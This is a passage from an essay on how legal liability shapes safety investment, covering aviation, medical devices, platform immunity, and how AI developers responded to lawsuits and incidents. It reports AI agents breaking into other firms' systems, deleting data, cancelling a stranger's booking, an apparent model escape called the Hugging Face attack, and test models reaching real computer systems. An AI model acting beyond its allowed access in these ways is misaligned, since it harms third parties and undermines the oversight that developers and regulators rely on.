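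For AI, the result supports the worry that users check a system less when its developer will pay for the mistakes. Ending liability for old AI models could still do harm, because a developer that runs a model on its own servers can add safeguards years after release, which an aircraft maker could not easily do for a plane it sold in 1975.

Liability may also have made flying more dangerous by making new planes expensive. Nelson and Drews (2008), in *Strict Product Liability and Safety*, report that the industry's liability expenses rose by 775% between 1976 and 1986, and they blame this rise for a 90% fall in sales of new small aircraft. People kept flying old planes or built their own. Nelson and Drews estimate that the ageing of the fleet raised the accident rate by 25% to 35% between 1981 and 2000. Their argument is weakest where they blame liability for the fall in sales, because the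 recession of the early 1980s also hurt sales. If liability caused only half of the fall, it also caused much less of the rise in accidents.

This study also concerns the level of liability, but the industry complained about unpredictability too. *A Policy Investigation of Product Liability* (1993) lists rising and unpredictable liability costs as the claimed main causes of the industry's decline, with manufacturers subject to a different law in each state. Nobody has worked out how much of the damage each one caused.

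An AI developer could have a similar effect by raising its prices to cover liability, if customers then kept using older models or switched to free ones with weaker safeguards. Older models may make more mistakes when used as agents because they are less capable, although they don't wear out as engines do.

### Safer scanners, and lawsuits over medical devices

Firms also invest in safety because their customers are frightened. In late 2009, news stories reported that some CT scanners had given patients too much radiation. In *Risk-Mitigating Technologies*, Galasso and Luo (2020) tracked patents and FDA clearances for radiation devices after those stories. They found that makers developed more technology to reduce the risk and introduced more new products.

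People came to see the scanners as more dangerous, while the rules on who pays for an injury stayed the same. The study therefore doesn't test the effect of either the level of liability or its clarity. It does show that a well-publicised accident can lead to safer products without any new liability rule. However, the FDA also began to take much longer to approve radiation devices, so some of the new safety work may have been done to satisfy the regulator.

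Galasso and Luo's earlier research on malpractice law is more direct evidence that liability encourages new technology. By their summary, patents on medical devices fell significantly after US states reduced doctors' exposure to malpractice suits. Doctors who have less to fear from lawsuits have less reason to pay for devices that prevent injuries, so inventors have less reason to develop them. The effect of liability seems to have passed from doctors to their suppliers. The reforms changed the level of liability, and the study again counts inventions, so it doesn't show how many injuries the lost inventions would have prevented.

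Firms may not choose the safety features that prevent the most harm. *Managing Medical Device Liability Through Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2023) points out that features differ in how much customers will pay for them and in how well they protect the firm in court. An AI developer might similarly add a confirmation prompt because it is easy to defend in court, even if more safety training would prevent more accidents.

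Galasso and Luo (2026), in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, combined records of product liability suits with records of new products from leading medical-device firms. After a lawsuit, the defendant and other firms in the same device category introduced fewer new products. Other categories were unaffected, and the firms did not patent less.

So the firms seem to have kept inventing but become slower to sell. They may have tested more before release, which in AI would count as safety investment, or they may have given up on useful products. Lawsuits also tend to follow dangerous devices, so the danger itself may have put firms off. And since a whole industry learns from a lawsuit both how much it might have to pay and how courts see its products, the study cannot separate the effect of the level of liability from the effect of its clarity. The effect on rivals suggests that a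 single suit over a rogue AI agent could make every company that sells agents more cautious.

### Whether product liability adds anything

Polinsky and Shavell (2010) argue in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* that liability often adds little to safety because customers already avoid products they think are dangerous and regulators ban some dangers outright. Many car makers, for example, fitted electronic stability control before the law required it, because buyers wanted it. Liability can add more when buyers and regulators overlook a danger. A shield that stops a lawnmower from throwing stones may be worth having even if few buyers understand its purpose, and a manufacturer may fit one if it expects to lose in court without it. However, a court may overlook the need for the shield for the same reason that buyers and regulators did.

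Polinsky and Shavell therefore expect liability to improve safety least for widely sold products, because journalists and regulators watch them closely. They cite studies of three such products.

| Product | What happened to liability | What happened to safety |
|---|---|---|
| Small aircraft | Makers' costs rose from $24 million in 1976 to $210 million in 1986 | Fatal accident rates fell more slowly than before |
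| Cars | Lawsuits over crash safety increased between 1950 and 1988 | The study found no clear effect on deaths |
| Diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough vaccine | Lawsuits rose from about 2 a year in 1978–80 to 217 a year in 1985–87 | The vaccine stayed the same |

The car study also examined five safety problems, including the fuel tank of the Ford Pinto. Liability was not necessary for the improvements that followed in any of the five cases, though it may have made some of them happen sooner. Polinsky and Shavell weigh this small benefit against the cost of the system, in which the two sides together spend more than a dollar on legal expenses for every dollar that reaches a victim.

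*The Easy Case for Products Liability Law* (Goldberg and Zipursky, 2010) replies that so few crude studies cannot justify giving up a whole body of law. Aircraft and vaccines are also odd examples, because a plane must not crash if it is to be any use, and biology leaves few ways to redesign a vaccine. The paper adds that Polinsky and Shavell never test markets and regulators as severely as they test liability. Markets can be slow, for instance. Defective Firestone tyres probably caused several hundred deaths over several years before the recall. Markets and regulators might also work less well without liability, because lawsuits can uncover the facts that journalists report and regulators act on.

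Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *A Skeptical Attitude About Product Liability Is Justified*, reply that they never proposed abolishing liability for all widely sold products, and that their critics cite no study showing that product liability reduced accidents. They are right that the evidence is missing, but the studies could easily have missed a real effect. Road deaths depend on drinking, speed, seat belts and many other factors, so the effect of a safer fuel tank in one car model would be hard to detect in the national total.

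All three studies cover years in which liability grew, so they test the effect of the amount of liability rather than its clarity. The best hint about clarity comes from interviews with executives at large firms, published in 1983 and cited by Goldberg and Zipursky. The executives said that liability influenced product design more than regulation or reputation did, but the interviews also showed that it often gave manufacturers no clear direction. If that is typical, unclear law can make firms take safety seriously while leaving them unsure what to do, and they may spend some of their safety money on the wrong things.

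### Customers and strangers

Polinsky and Shavell limit their scepticism about product liability to harm that a product does to the firm's own customers. They think the case for liability is stronger when a firm harms strangers, because customers do not punish it for that. A pizzeria that gives its customers food poisoning will lose business, but one whose delivery vans hit pedestrians probably won't. After the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill in 1989, Exxon's quarterly revenue rose from $22.2 billion to $23.6 billion.

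The research on liability reflects this difference. Pilots, drivers, patients and parents who vaccinate their children use the product themselves or choose it for somebody close to them, and studies of those products found little or no improvement in safety from manufacturers' liability. The Texas drillers and the factories with protected parent companies polluted other people's land and water, and liability clearly changed how much those firms did to prevent harm.

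Much of the scepticism about product liability also applies to AI when the harm is to customers. Hundreds of millions of people use the leading chatbots, and journalists report failures within hours, so developers would work on everyday errors even if nobody could sue them. The argument is weaker for rare failures, which customers cannot anticipate, and for dangers that a regulator would have to catch. No agency certifies AI models as thoroughly as the Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft, or investigates every AI accident as the National Transportation Safety Board investigates every civil aircraft accident.

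The argument that the market will take care of safety mostly fails for third parties, though not completely. A company that buys AI may worry about a supplier whose agents break into other firms' systems, and OpenAI tightened its safeguards after the Hugging Face attack before any court had ordered it to pay. Some precautions also protect both customers and third parties. For example, an agent that asks before deleting data is safer for PocketOS and for the motorist with a booking.

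But customers can also benefit from behaviour that harms a stranger. Andrew tried to undo what his agent had done to the stranger on the waiting list, but another customer might have been delighted, and might even have paid extra for an agent that gets results. The developer then profits from the behaviour that liability is supposed to discourage.

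## What platform immunity did to precaution

Much of the harm done through online platforms also falls on strangers. Someone accused of fraud in an anonymous post may never have used the website that hosts it. For about thirty years, US law has protected websites from most suits over what their users post, so the history of platforms shows how firms treat other people's losses when they rarely have to pay for them.

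### Two rulings that made moderation dangerous

In the early 1990s, CompuServe and Prodigy ran online forums for their subscribers. In *Cubby v. CompuServe* (1991), a small business sued CompuServe, alleging that a newsletter on one of its forums had defamed the business. CompuServe had not reviewed the newsletter before it appeared. A federal court in New York treated CompuServe much like a bookshop, which is liable for a defamatory book only if it knew or had reason to know what was in it.

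Prodigy took more care. It presented itself as a service for families, published content rules, ran software that blocked offensive words and had forum leaders enforce the rules. In October 1994, an unidentified user of its Money Talk board accused Stratton Oakmont, a Long Island brokerage firm, of fraud. In *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (1995), a New York trial court held that Prodigy's control over content made it a publisher, so it could be liable for the post as a newspaper can be for a letter it prints.

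Neither decision bound courts in the rest of the country, so online services could not be sure when they would be liable. But together, the two rulings made it seem safest not to review what users posted.

Suppose a forum's users post 1,000 defamatory messages a year, each of which does $1,000 of harm, and moderators who cost $50,000 would catch 900 of them.

| Rule | Forum's bill without moderators | Forum's bill with moderators |
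|---|---|---|
| Liable only if it moderates | $0 | $150,000 |
| Never liable | $0 | $50,000 |
| Always liable | $1,000,000 | $150,000 |

Moderation would prevent $900,000 of harm for $50,000, but under the first rule it costs the forum $150,000 and saves it nothing. Even if the forum saw only an even chance that a court would follow *Stratton Oakmont*, moderating would have an expected cost of $100,000, which is still worse than doing nothing. In the usual accident model, more care makes a firm less likely to have to pay, but here it made the firm more likely to. That would discourage precaution however clearly the courts had stated the rule.

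The courts might have corrected this themselves, but Congress acted first. In 1999, New York's highest court relied on ordinary defamation law in refusing to treat Prodigy as the publisher of messages that an impostor had sent through its service.

### What Section 230 took away

Representatives Christopher Cox and Ron Wyden wrote Section 230 largely in response to the Prodigy case, and it became law in February 1996. It bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. A separate clause protects services that remove objectionable material in good faith. The law does not affect federal criminal law or intellectual property claims.

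In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), a federal appeals court held that Section 230 protected AOL from liability for posts even after someone complained about them. This ruled out a narrower reading, in which the law removed the penalty for moderating but left services liable for posts they knew about. Someone had posted advertisements on AOL for T-shirts joking about the Oklahoma City bombing and listed Kenneth Zeran's telephone number. Zeran received many angry calls and said AOL was slow to remove the advertisements after he complained. The court reasoned that a service liable for every post it had been warned about would tend to delete whatever anyone objected to.

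This put the forum in the second row of the table. It will hire moderators if a cleaner forum brings in more than $50,000 from subscribers or advertisers, and many platforms moderate heavily for that reason. This motive is much weaker when the victim is not a customer the platform wants to keep. Matthew Herrick's former boyfriend created fake profiles of him on the dating app Grindr, and more than a thousand men came to his home and workplace looking for sex. Herrick said that he and others had complained to Grindr about 100 times. Federal courts dismissed his case against Grindr, mainly under Section 230.

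The law covered every US service at once, so researchers have no unprotected services to compare with protected ones. Economists have instead modelled what platforms would do if they were liable, and researchers have studied later laws that narrowed the protection or imposed new duties.

### When a liable platform screens

*Holding Platforms Liable* (Hua and Spier, 2024) models a platform that charges firms, such as advertisers, for contact with its users. Some of the firms are harmful. The platform can raise its price until the harmful firms leave, or pay to investigate firms and block the harmful ones it finds.

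Suppose a fifth of the advertisers are fraudsters. Each contact with a user earns a fraudster $60 and costs the user $100, while an honest advertiser earns $50 and harms nobody. If victims can collect nothing from fraudsters, the platform charges advertisers $50 per contact and everyone joins. If the platform isn't liable, it makes $50 from every fraudulent contact and has no reason to investigate.

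If the platform instead owes $90 for each fraudulent contact, it loses $40 on it. That equals society's net loss, which is the user's $100 minus the fraudster's $60, so the platform investigates exactly as much as it should. Liability for the full $100 would lead it to investigate too much, because it would ignore the $10 that the fraudster keeps after paying the fee. (Anyone who gives no weight to a fraudster's profits will want more liability than this model recommends.)

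The result changes if fraudsters have money that victims can recover. If victims can collect $12 from them for each contact, a contact is worth only $48 to a fraudster. The platform can charge $48 and keep everyone, or charge $50 and keep only the honest four fifths, which brings in an average of $40 per original advertiser. Without liability, it charges $48. If it owes more than $40 per fraudulent contact, it charges $50, and the fraudsters leave without any investigation. Once victims can collect more than $20 per contact from fraudsters, the platform prefers to drive them away even if it owes nothing itself.

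Hua and Spier find a weaker case for liability on shopping sites, where buyers can refuse to deal with a seller. If buyers can see how carefully the site checks its sellers, and take all the possible harm into account, they will pay less when the goods are more likely to be dangerous, which gives the site enough reason to screen sellers without liability. Liability is useful when buyers cannot see how carefully the site checks, or when the goods injure people other than the buyer.

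A developer that sells access to an AI model has the same two tools, so this result strengthens the case for residual liability, though not for open-weight models.

### When screening removes too much

Platforms that screen advertisers sometimes block honest ones by mistake and lose their fees. Hua and Spier find that this loss makes platforms screen less, so the best level of liability is at least as high as it would be without these mistakes.

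Ordinary posts are different because each earns the platform very little. Suppose a post earns a tenth of a cent and has a 1-in-100,000 chance of leading to a $10,000 judgment. The expected judgment is 10 cents, a hundred times what the post earns, so the platform deletes it even though it is almost certainly lawful. DuPont left the implant market for much the same reason. Deleting such posts reduces the platform's liability but doesn't make it any better at telling harmful posts from harmless ones.

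Even accurate removal can have drawbacks. *Platform Liability and Innovation* (Jeon, Lefouili and Madio, 2021) studies a marketplace where some sellers invent products and others copy them, sometimes illegally. Buyers know which is which, and the copies do not hurt them. The law requires the marketplace to search for illegal copies and remove any it finds.

Suppose more removals raise an inventor's expected profit from $7 to $8 per buyer. If higher prices then reduce the number of buyers from 1,000 to 800, the inventor's total profit falls from $7,000 to $6,400, and fewer people invent. If 950 buyers stay, the total rises to $7,600. The effect on innovation therefore depends on how readily buyers leave. The model assumes that the marketplace never removes a lawful copy by mistake, so it does not account for one of the main objections to platform liability.

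Jeon and colleagues also compare this duty to search with strict liability, and in their example the duty tends to do better when inventors have trouble proving their losses from a copy. A marketplace that must meet a screening standard has a reason to screen even if few inventors could win damages. Similarly, a clear standard of care can keep an AI developer careful even when many accidents go untraced.

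### The exception for sex trafficking

In April 2018, Congress removed part of Section 230's protection for services that knowingly facilitate sex trafficking. The law, usually called FOSTA, also made it a federal crime to run a website with the intent to promote prostitution.

Craigslist, a classified advertising site, closed its whole US personals section within days of the Senate vote, saying it could not take the risk without jeopardising its other services. Most of the personal advertisements had nothing to do with trafficking. Spending more on checking them would have made Craigslist more likely to learn of a crime, and the law penalised knowledge, so closing the section was the surer way to remove the risk.

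Researchers have struggled to measure FOSTA's effect on trafficking. The FBI seized Backpage, the leading site for sex advertisements, five days before the president signed the law, so either event could have caused a change in advertising that month. In 2021, the Government Accountability Office found that prosecutors had used the new offence only once and that no court had awarded damages under it. It also reported that sites had moved abroad, which made evidence harder to gather.

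Withdrawal may have made some people less safe. Danielle Blunt and Ariel Wolf surveyed 98 sex workers who worked online, and about a third reported more violence from clients after FOSTA. The sample was small, and people who had suffered were perhaps more likely to answer. Scott Cunningham, Gregory DeAngelo and John Tripp used a better design to study a related question, comparing US cities before and after Craigslist opened a section for erotic services in the 2000s. They estimated that the section reduced murders of women by 10% to 17%, a surprisingly large effect, possibly because sex workers could screen clients online. None of this evidence suggests that FOSTA made platforms better at finding traffickers.

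### Germany's law on illegal posts

Germany's 2017 Network Enforcement Act, which applied fully from January 2018, required large social networks to remove obviously illegal posts within 24 hours of a complaint and most other illegal posts within a week. A network that systematically failed to do so risked a fine of up to €50 million, but it faced no fine for deleting lawful posts.

Raphaela Andres and Olga Slivko compared tweets by followers of the far-right AfD party in Germany with tweets by followers of a similar party in Austria, where the law did not apply. Hateful language about migration fell in Germany relative to Austria, while tweets on other subjects did not change. To look for effects offline, Rafael Jiménez Durán, Karsten Müller and Carlo Schwarz compared German towns where the AfD had more and fewer followers on social media. They found that anti-refugee hate crimes fell by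 about 1% for each additional standard deviation of far-right social media use. The effect is small, but it is a reduction in harm to strangers as well as in the number of posts.

How much lawful speech disappeared is harder to establish. In the first half of 2018, Twitter removed about 11% of the posts reported under the law, Facebook 21% and YouTube 27%, so the networks were clearly not deleting everything that was reported. But these figures leave out the many posts they removed under their own rules. In 2024, The Future of Free Speech, a research centre that campaigns for free expression, examined deleted comments on German Facebook pages and YouTube channels and judged about 99% of them lawful. It could not tell how many would have been deleted without the law, since networks and page owners delete lawful spam and insults anyway.

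The German law seems to have produced more precaution than FOSTA did. It specified what networks had to do and by when, and a single missed post did not expose them to a fine. Under FOSTA, one bad advertisement could lead to a lawsuit or a prosecution, and Craigslist earned little from the advertisements it gave up.

### Marketplaces that handle the goods

US courts have been less consistent about online shops. In 2019, a federal appeals court held that Amazon was not the seller of goods that other firms sold on its site, and so was not strictly liable for their defects. Buchalter (2026), a US law firm, describes two California decisions that reached the opposite result. In *Bolger v. Amazon* (2020), a court held that Amazon could be strictly liable for a defective laptop battery, and emphasised how involved Amazon had been in the sale, since it had stored and shipped the battery.

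If the law had stopped at *Bolger*, Amazon could have reduced its exposure to liability by handling fewer goods itself, even though a warehouse is a good place to inspect them. *Bolger* resembled the Prodigy ruling in this respect. *Loomis v. Amazon* (2021) weakened the incentive to handle fewer goods by holding that Amazon could be liable for a hoverboard that an overseas seller had shipped directly to the buyer.

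A few months after *Loomis*, Amazon announced that it would pay customers' claims of up to $1,000 for injuries and damage caused by other sellers' goods, and it tightened its requirement that larger sellers carry insurance. These changes help victims, but they don't show that the goods became safer, and there is little evidence on whether the rulings reduced injuries.

The theory is also inconclusive. *Should Platforms be Held Liable for Defective Third-Party Goods?* (Zennyo, 2023) models a marketplace that, given the choice, accepts no liability, because sharing it would weaken sellers' incentives to make safe products. In the model, compulsory liability can leave buyers better or worse off. The case for it is stronger if the marketplace can screen out sellers who could not pay.

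### Lawsuits over design

Herrick argued that Grindr was a defective product because it lacked features that could have stopped the fake profiles. The courts held that his claim still depended on what another user had posted. Lawyers have since had more success when the harm comes from something the platform itself built.

In 2017, three young men died in Wisconsin when their car hit a tree at more than 100 miles an hour. One of them had been using a Snapchat filter that displayed the user's speed. Their parents argued that the filter encouraged reckless driving. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), a federal appeals court let the claim proceed because it concerned Snap's duty to design a reasonably safe product and didn't depend on anyone posting the picture. Snap removed the filter a few weeks later but kept the rest of the app, so this withdrawal was also a precaution.

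The boundary is still hard to predict. In 2023, a federal judge in California went feature by feature through hundreds of claims that social networks had harmed children. She allowed some claims over weak parental controls and barred others over how the networks recommended posts. A year later, an appeals court in Philadelphia held that TikTok's recommendations were its own speech. Section 230 therefore did not protect TikTok when its algorithm showed a ten-year-old girl a "blackout challenge" that she died attempting.

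Design claims encourage safety better than the Prodigy rule because a better design makes a company less likely to lose in court. They are also easy to apply to AI. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, for example, the judge treated a chatbot app as a product.

### Text that a company's own model writes

Section 230 probably does not cover most of what a chatbot writes. It protects a service only for information from "another information content provider", and it defines a provider as anyone even partly responsible for creating or developing the information. A developer whose model composes a false accusation is very likely at least partly responsible for it. Cox and Wyden have both said they did not mean to protect generative AI. The best argument for coverage concerns summaries that closely follow other people's websites, and no US appeals court has settled it.

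European law similarly protects companies that host other people's material, and two German courts have considered whether this protection or related rules cover Google's AI summaries. In the case before LG München I (2026), a regional court in Munich, Google's search box suggested searching for a publishing house together with the German word for "scam". People who did so saw a summary that began with "Yes" and accused the publisher of dubious business practices. Google's model had confused the publisher with other companies, and none of the linked pages made the connection.

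On 28 May 2026, the court held that the summary was Google's own statement, so Google could not rely on the rules for hosts or search engines. The court said Google alone controlled the algorithms and could have compared the summary with its sources. It also said that if Google were not responsible, the publisher would lack legal protection, since it could hardly sue websites that had never made the accusation. The court issued an injunction against repeating the claims and did not award damages. Google will appeal, according to Security Management.

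Four days later, LG Berlin II (2026) rejected a perfume company's trademark claim over AI summaries that listed cheap imitations of its scents. It held that Google merely provided the technical means of presenting other people's content. *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), by the German law firm Grünecker, describes the two decisions as taking markedly different views of Google's role. They conflict less than they seem to, because the trademark claim depended on whether Google had used the brand names in its own commercial communication, and the Berlin summaries repeated comparisons that other websites had made. Google could be responsible for statements its model adds, but not for those it repeats from other sites.

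That rule would encourage the useful precaution of checking each summary against its sources. Google seems able to fix particular errors. After the publisher complained, summaries warned readers not to confuse the publisher with the dubious company. Schneier (2026), in *AI and Liability*, welcomes the prospect that Google will have to invest until such errors are extremely rare, but says the ruling could be devastating for the feature.

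A strict check that allowed only summaries supported by their linked sources would remove more than half of Google's correct answers. The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026) cites an analysis by the start-up Oumi, which found that 91% of Google's summaries were correct but that the linked sources did not support 56% of the correct ones. Google could also stop summarising searches that pair a company's name with a word like "scam", and it would lose very little by doing so.

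### A clear immunity and a doubtful one

A developer normally has more reason to be careful when its immunity is uncertain than when it is guaranteed, because it may still have to pay damages. But this assumes that its precautions do not affect the odds that the immunity applies.

For the early online services, the chance of liability depended on the precautions they took. Suppose the AI developer in the invented example is sure to keep its immunity if it leaves its model's output alone, but has an even chance of losing it if it filters or corrects that output. Filtering would cost it at least $13.1 million in care and expected damages, and doing nothing would cost it nothing, so it takes no care. If it had a one-in-four chance of paying damages regardless of what it did, it would spend $4 million on care.

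A US court could accidentally create this incentive by protecting AI summaries that merely repeat their sources while exposing a company to liability if it edits the summaries for accuracy. A safe harbour would do the opposite, because it would protect only developers that take specified precautions. Section 230 gives developers very little defence when an AI agent deletes a database or cancels a stranger's booking, because the lawsuit would not be over information that another person posted.

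## What AI companies have done when liability threatened

US courts have dismissed most lawsuits against online platforms over what users post, but they have let some families' claims against chatbot makers go ahead. Several of these chatbot makers changed their products soon after a family sued. Almost none of their safety spending is public, so researchers can rarely compare what a company spent before and after a lawsuit to find out whether lawsuits increase safety investment.

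### Public figures on safety spending

US accounting rules require a listed company to report its total spending on research and development, but not how much of that is for safety. Safety spending would also be hard to separate from the rest, because training a model to follow instructions can make it both safer and easier to sell.

In July 2023, OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to a new team studying how to control AI much smarter than people. It broke up in May 2024, and Fortune reported that the team had never received that share. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, told the magazine later that year that the number of staff working on the safety of human-level AI had fallen from about 30 to about 16. This is one critic's estimate, and it excludes people who secure the company's systems or watch for misuse.

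OpenAI's August 2026 figure of roughly 20% for monitoring excludes salaries, testing before release and the cost of delays. Converting it to dollars would require knowing how much computing power the monitored models use. An OpenAI spokesperson said customers will not pay for the monitoring directly, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. OpenAI could still recover the cost through its general prices.

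Trout, using figures from mid-2025, was unsure whether Anthropic could survive a $20 billion liability. It now probably could. Anthropic published the prospectus for its stock market listing on 26 October 2026, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates that the company has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion. However, it has also committed to buying roughly $800 billion of computing power.

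The largest safety cost in Anthropic's IPO filing may be a delay. *Anthropic IPO filing flags legal risks as Claude advisor offering expands* (Almazora, 2026) reports that Anthropic delayed pre-training, the first stage of building a model, by more than a month for its next frontier model while it strengthened its protections against theft. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, 45% more than in the second. If the delay set all of that growth back by a month, it would cost about $2 billion in a similar quarter. That estimate is surely too high, because customers keep buying the existing models, but even a tenth of it would pay for a few hundred researchers.

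Mowshowitz thinks that in the filing, Anthropic plays down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety in order to look normal to investors. If so, a prospectus may understate safety spending, while a company's posts about its safety work are more likely to exaggerate it.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades companies on their safety practices, not their spending. According to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index*, seven experts assessed nine companies using public documents and the companies' survey answers. No company scored above a C+ overall. On existential safety, the two best received a D+ and six received an F. The experts did not audit the companies, so a cheap but well-written policy could earn a better grade than an expensive programme unknown outside the company. They stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, before the Hugging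 Face attack.

### What Anthropic tells investors about lawsuits

Anthropic's prospectus warns of claims for product liability, negligence, failure to warn and breaches of consumer protection law. Almazora reports that the company considers it an open question whether AI systems are products or services, and that the answer could affect how much liability it bears.

Reuters had seen an earlier, confidential draft, and Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents* reports more of the doubts in it. Anthropic did not know whether the law would treat AI systems like online platforms, or when an agent's action would bind the person who deployed it. It also warned that the liability caps in its contracts might not be "enforceable or adequate". Most of these doubts are about coverage and allocation, and they show that a leading developer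 finds its liability as unclear as the lawyers do.

Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), did little in September to clarify who is liable for what AI agents do. He rejected the idea that agents "break loose" and suggested that liability would fall on the developers or users who instruct them. But he also asked whether an innocent user should be responsible for a result that nobody foresaw. In October, the FTC sent Anthropic a compulsory request for information on consumer protection, privacy and product safety.

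Anthropic warns in its S-1 filing that even the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover the loss from a catastrophe, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026).

*Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) counts 93 pages of risk factors in Anthropic's 335-page prospectus. The prospectus of its rival SpaceX has 38 in more than 250 pages. The page count is a poor measure of how much Anthropic fears being sued over its models, because investors can sue a company whose prospectus omits a serious risk, which gives its lawyers good reason to list everything. The State of AI points out that this legal exposure also makes a prospectus different from the warnings about AI that Anthropic has long given as part of its brand.

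Anthropic also tells investors that safety measures can hurt its business. EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026) reports the company's warning that added safety testing could affect its competitive position, and Almazora reports a similar warning that pauses could delay revenue and let competitors pull ahead. OpenAI filed for its own listing in June 2026, but the filing was confidential, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*.

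### Character.AI and its younger users

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies in October 2024. Within about a day, the company announced a pop-up that would direct users who mentioned self-harm to a suicide prevention line, and changes to make minors less likely to see suggestive content. It said it had already been investing in safety for six months. A few days after two Texas families sued in December, the company announced a separate model for teenagers and promised parental controls.

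Character.AI made its biggest change a year after Garcia's lawsuit. On 29 October 2025, it said that users under 18 would lose open-ended conversations with its chatbots by 25 November. The company attributed the decision to news reports and to questions from regulators about how such conversations affect teenagers even when filters work perfectly. It did not mention the lawsuits, although three more families had sued in September. The FTC had begun an inquiry into chatbots and children that month, California had passed a law on companion chatbots in October, and the day before the announcement two senators had proposed banning such chatbots for minors.

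According to the company, minors made up less than a tenth of the app's users. Giving them up therefore meant losing fairly few users, and it removed those most likely to bring a ruinous lawsuit. Craigslist made a similar choice when it closed its personals section.

The May 2025 ruling in Garcia's case clarified the law more than any of the lawsuits did, but the company made no change on this scale in the next few weeks. It seems to have responded more to new accusations and political pressure than to clearer law. However, one company's timing is weak evidence, and its engineers may have needed the months after the ruling to prepare.

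### OpenAI's parental controls

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI on 26 August 2025. Their 16-year-old son Adam had killed himself in April after months of conversations with ChatGPT. On the day they sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations and said it would introduce parental controls, which it released 34 days later. Parents can link their account to their child's, set hours when the child can't use ChatGPT, and receive an alert if OpenAI detects signs of acute distress.

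OpenAI cited recent "heartbreaking" cases of people using ChatGPT in a crisis as its reason, and later said the work had already been under way. That is plausible, since 34 days is very little time to build such a system from scratch. The lawsuit may therefore only have brought forward controls that OpenAI was already planning. If OpenAI had no such plans, it could evidently have built the controls much earlier.

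OpenAI faced pressure beyond the Raines' lawsuit. The day before they sued, 44 attorneys general warned AI companies about harm to children. The FTC also included OpenAI in its inquiry, and Matthew Raine and Megan Garcia testified before a Senate subcommittee in September.

Meta, which was not a defendant in either family's case, offers a rough comparison. In August 2025, Reuters revealed internal Meta rules that allowed its chatbots to have "sensual" conversations with children. Within weeks, Meta said it was training its chatbots not to discuss self-harm or romance with teenagers, and in October it announced parental controls. Pressure from publicity and regulators would therefore probably have led OpenAI to make some of its changes even if the Raines had not sued. But a lawsuit against one company can also frighten its rivals, as it did among makers of medical devices, so Meta's changes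 do not show what would have happened if nobody had sued.

OpenAI's legal trouble over children continued after it introduced the new controls. Stan (2026) reports in *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing* that 42 attorneys general were investigating the company in June 2026 over issues including user safety and child protection. Hashim and Irwin (2026) report in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that eight attorneys general sued it in October.

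### Pauses that no court ordered

OpenAI has taken its most expensive known precautions without any known legal judgment against it. It paused some training in August 2026, after the Hugging Face attack, citing early evidence that its next model might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its safety framework, according to SmarterX. Under its new monitoring rules, staff should receive an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity and must pause the run if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm (Fortune, 2026).

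Fear of lawsuits may have contributed, because after the July attack OpenAI could no longer tell a court that such an escape was unforeseeable. It was also preparing to sell shares, regulators were watching, and customers that give agents access to their systems would notice a second break-in. But OpenAI's stated reason was what its next model might be able to do, and nobody could yet sue over that. This suggests the danger itself matters to the company, though companies are unlikely to name fear of lawsuits as their reason.

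Anthropic's month-long delay is easier to explain. Stolen model weights would hurt Anthropic itself, so it would have good reason to protect them even if nobody could sue.

Anthropic's suspension of some pre-release cybersecurity evaluations, reported by Almazora, is more troubling. It followed an accident in tests with an outside partner, when an error left a test environment connected to the internet and four models reached real computer systems in sessions lasting between 10 and 34 hours. Running fewer tests reduces accidents during testing, but developers also need evaluations to find dangerous behaviour. If courts made developers pay reliably for accidents in tests but only rarely for harm from released models, developers would have a reason to test less, much as *Stratton Oakmont* gave forums a reason not to moderate.

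### Other reasons for spending more or less

Each explanation for a developer's spending implies a different response to a change in the law. The table distinguishes a law that is only clearer from one that also makes the developer expect to bear more of the loss.

| Main influence on spending | If liability becomes clearer but the expected share stays the same | If the expected share also rises |
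|---|---|---|
| Fear of damages | Could rise or fall, depending on the rule | Rises |
| Reputation | Little change | Rises only if more lawsuits bring more bad publicity |
| Racing with rivals | Little change | Rises most if the rule covers every rival |
| Regulation | Little change; spending follows regulators' deadlines | Little change |
| Technical limits | Little change | More delays and withdrawn products, but slower gains in safety |
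| Staff conviction | Little change | Little change; companies continue to differ |

Plenty of evidence suggests that AI companies are racing each other. *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO* (Stan, 2026) reports that in one fortnight in June 2026, both companies called for a global slowdown in frontier AI, released new flagship models and filed to sell shares. By August, both were slowing some of their work and the frontier companies had signed a letter on "pacing" development, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as ruling out most of this pacing unless the whole industry joins in. The Raines alleged that OpenAI had cut short the safety testing of an earlier model to release it before a Google announcement.

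A developer in a race should prefer rules that also bind its rivals. In September, OpenAI's head of global affairs asked for mandatory national safety requirements (Lehane 2026, *The AI policy window is open*). The request fits that preference, though a large company may also like rules that a newcomer would struggle to afford.

Neither regulation nor the threat of lawsuits has stopped AI companies from cutting back on safety measures. An outside review found that the leading companies had quietly backed away from some safety protocols, according to Here & Now's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026). That was in July 2026, when California's frontier AI law was already in force and dozens of attorneys general were investigating OpenAI. Competition is the most likely cause, but some of the old protocols may not have been worth keeping.

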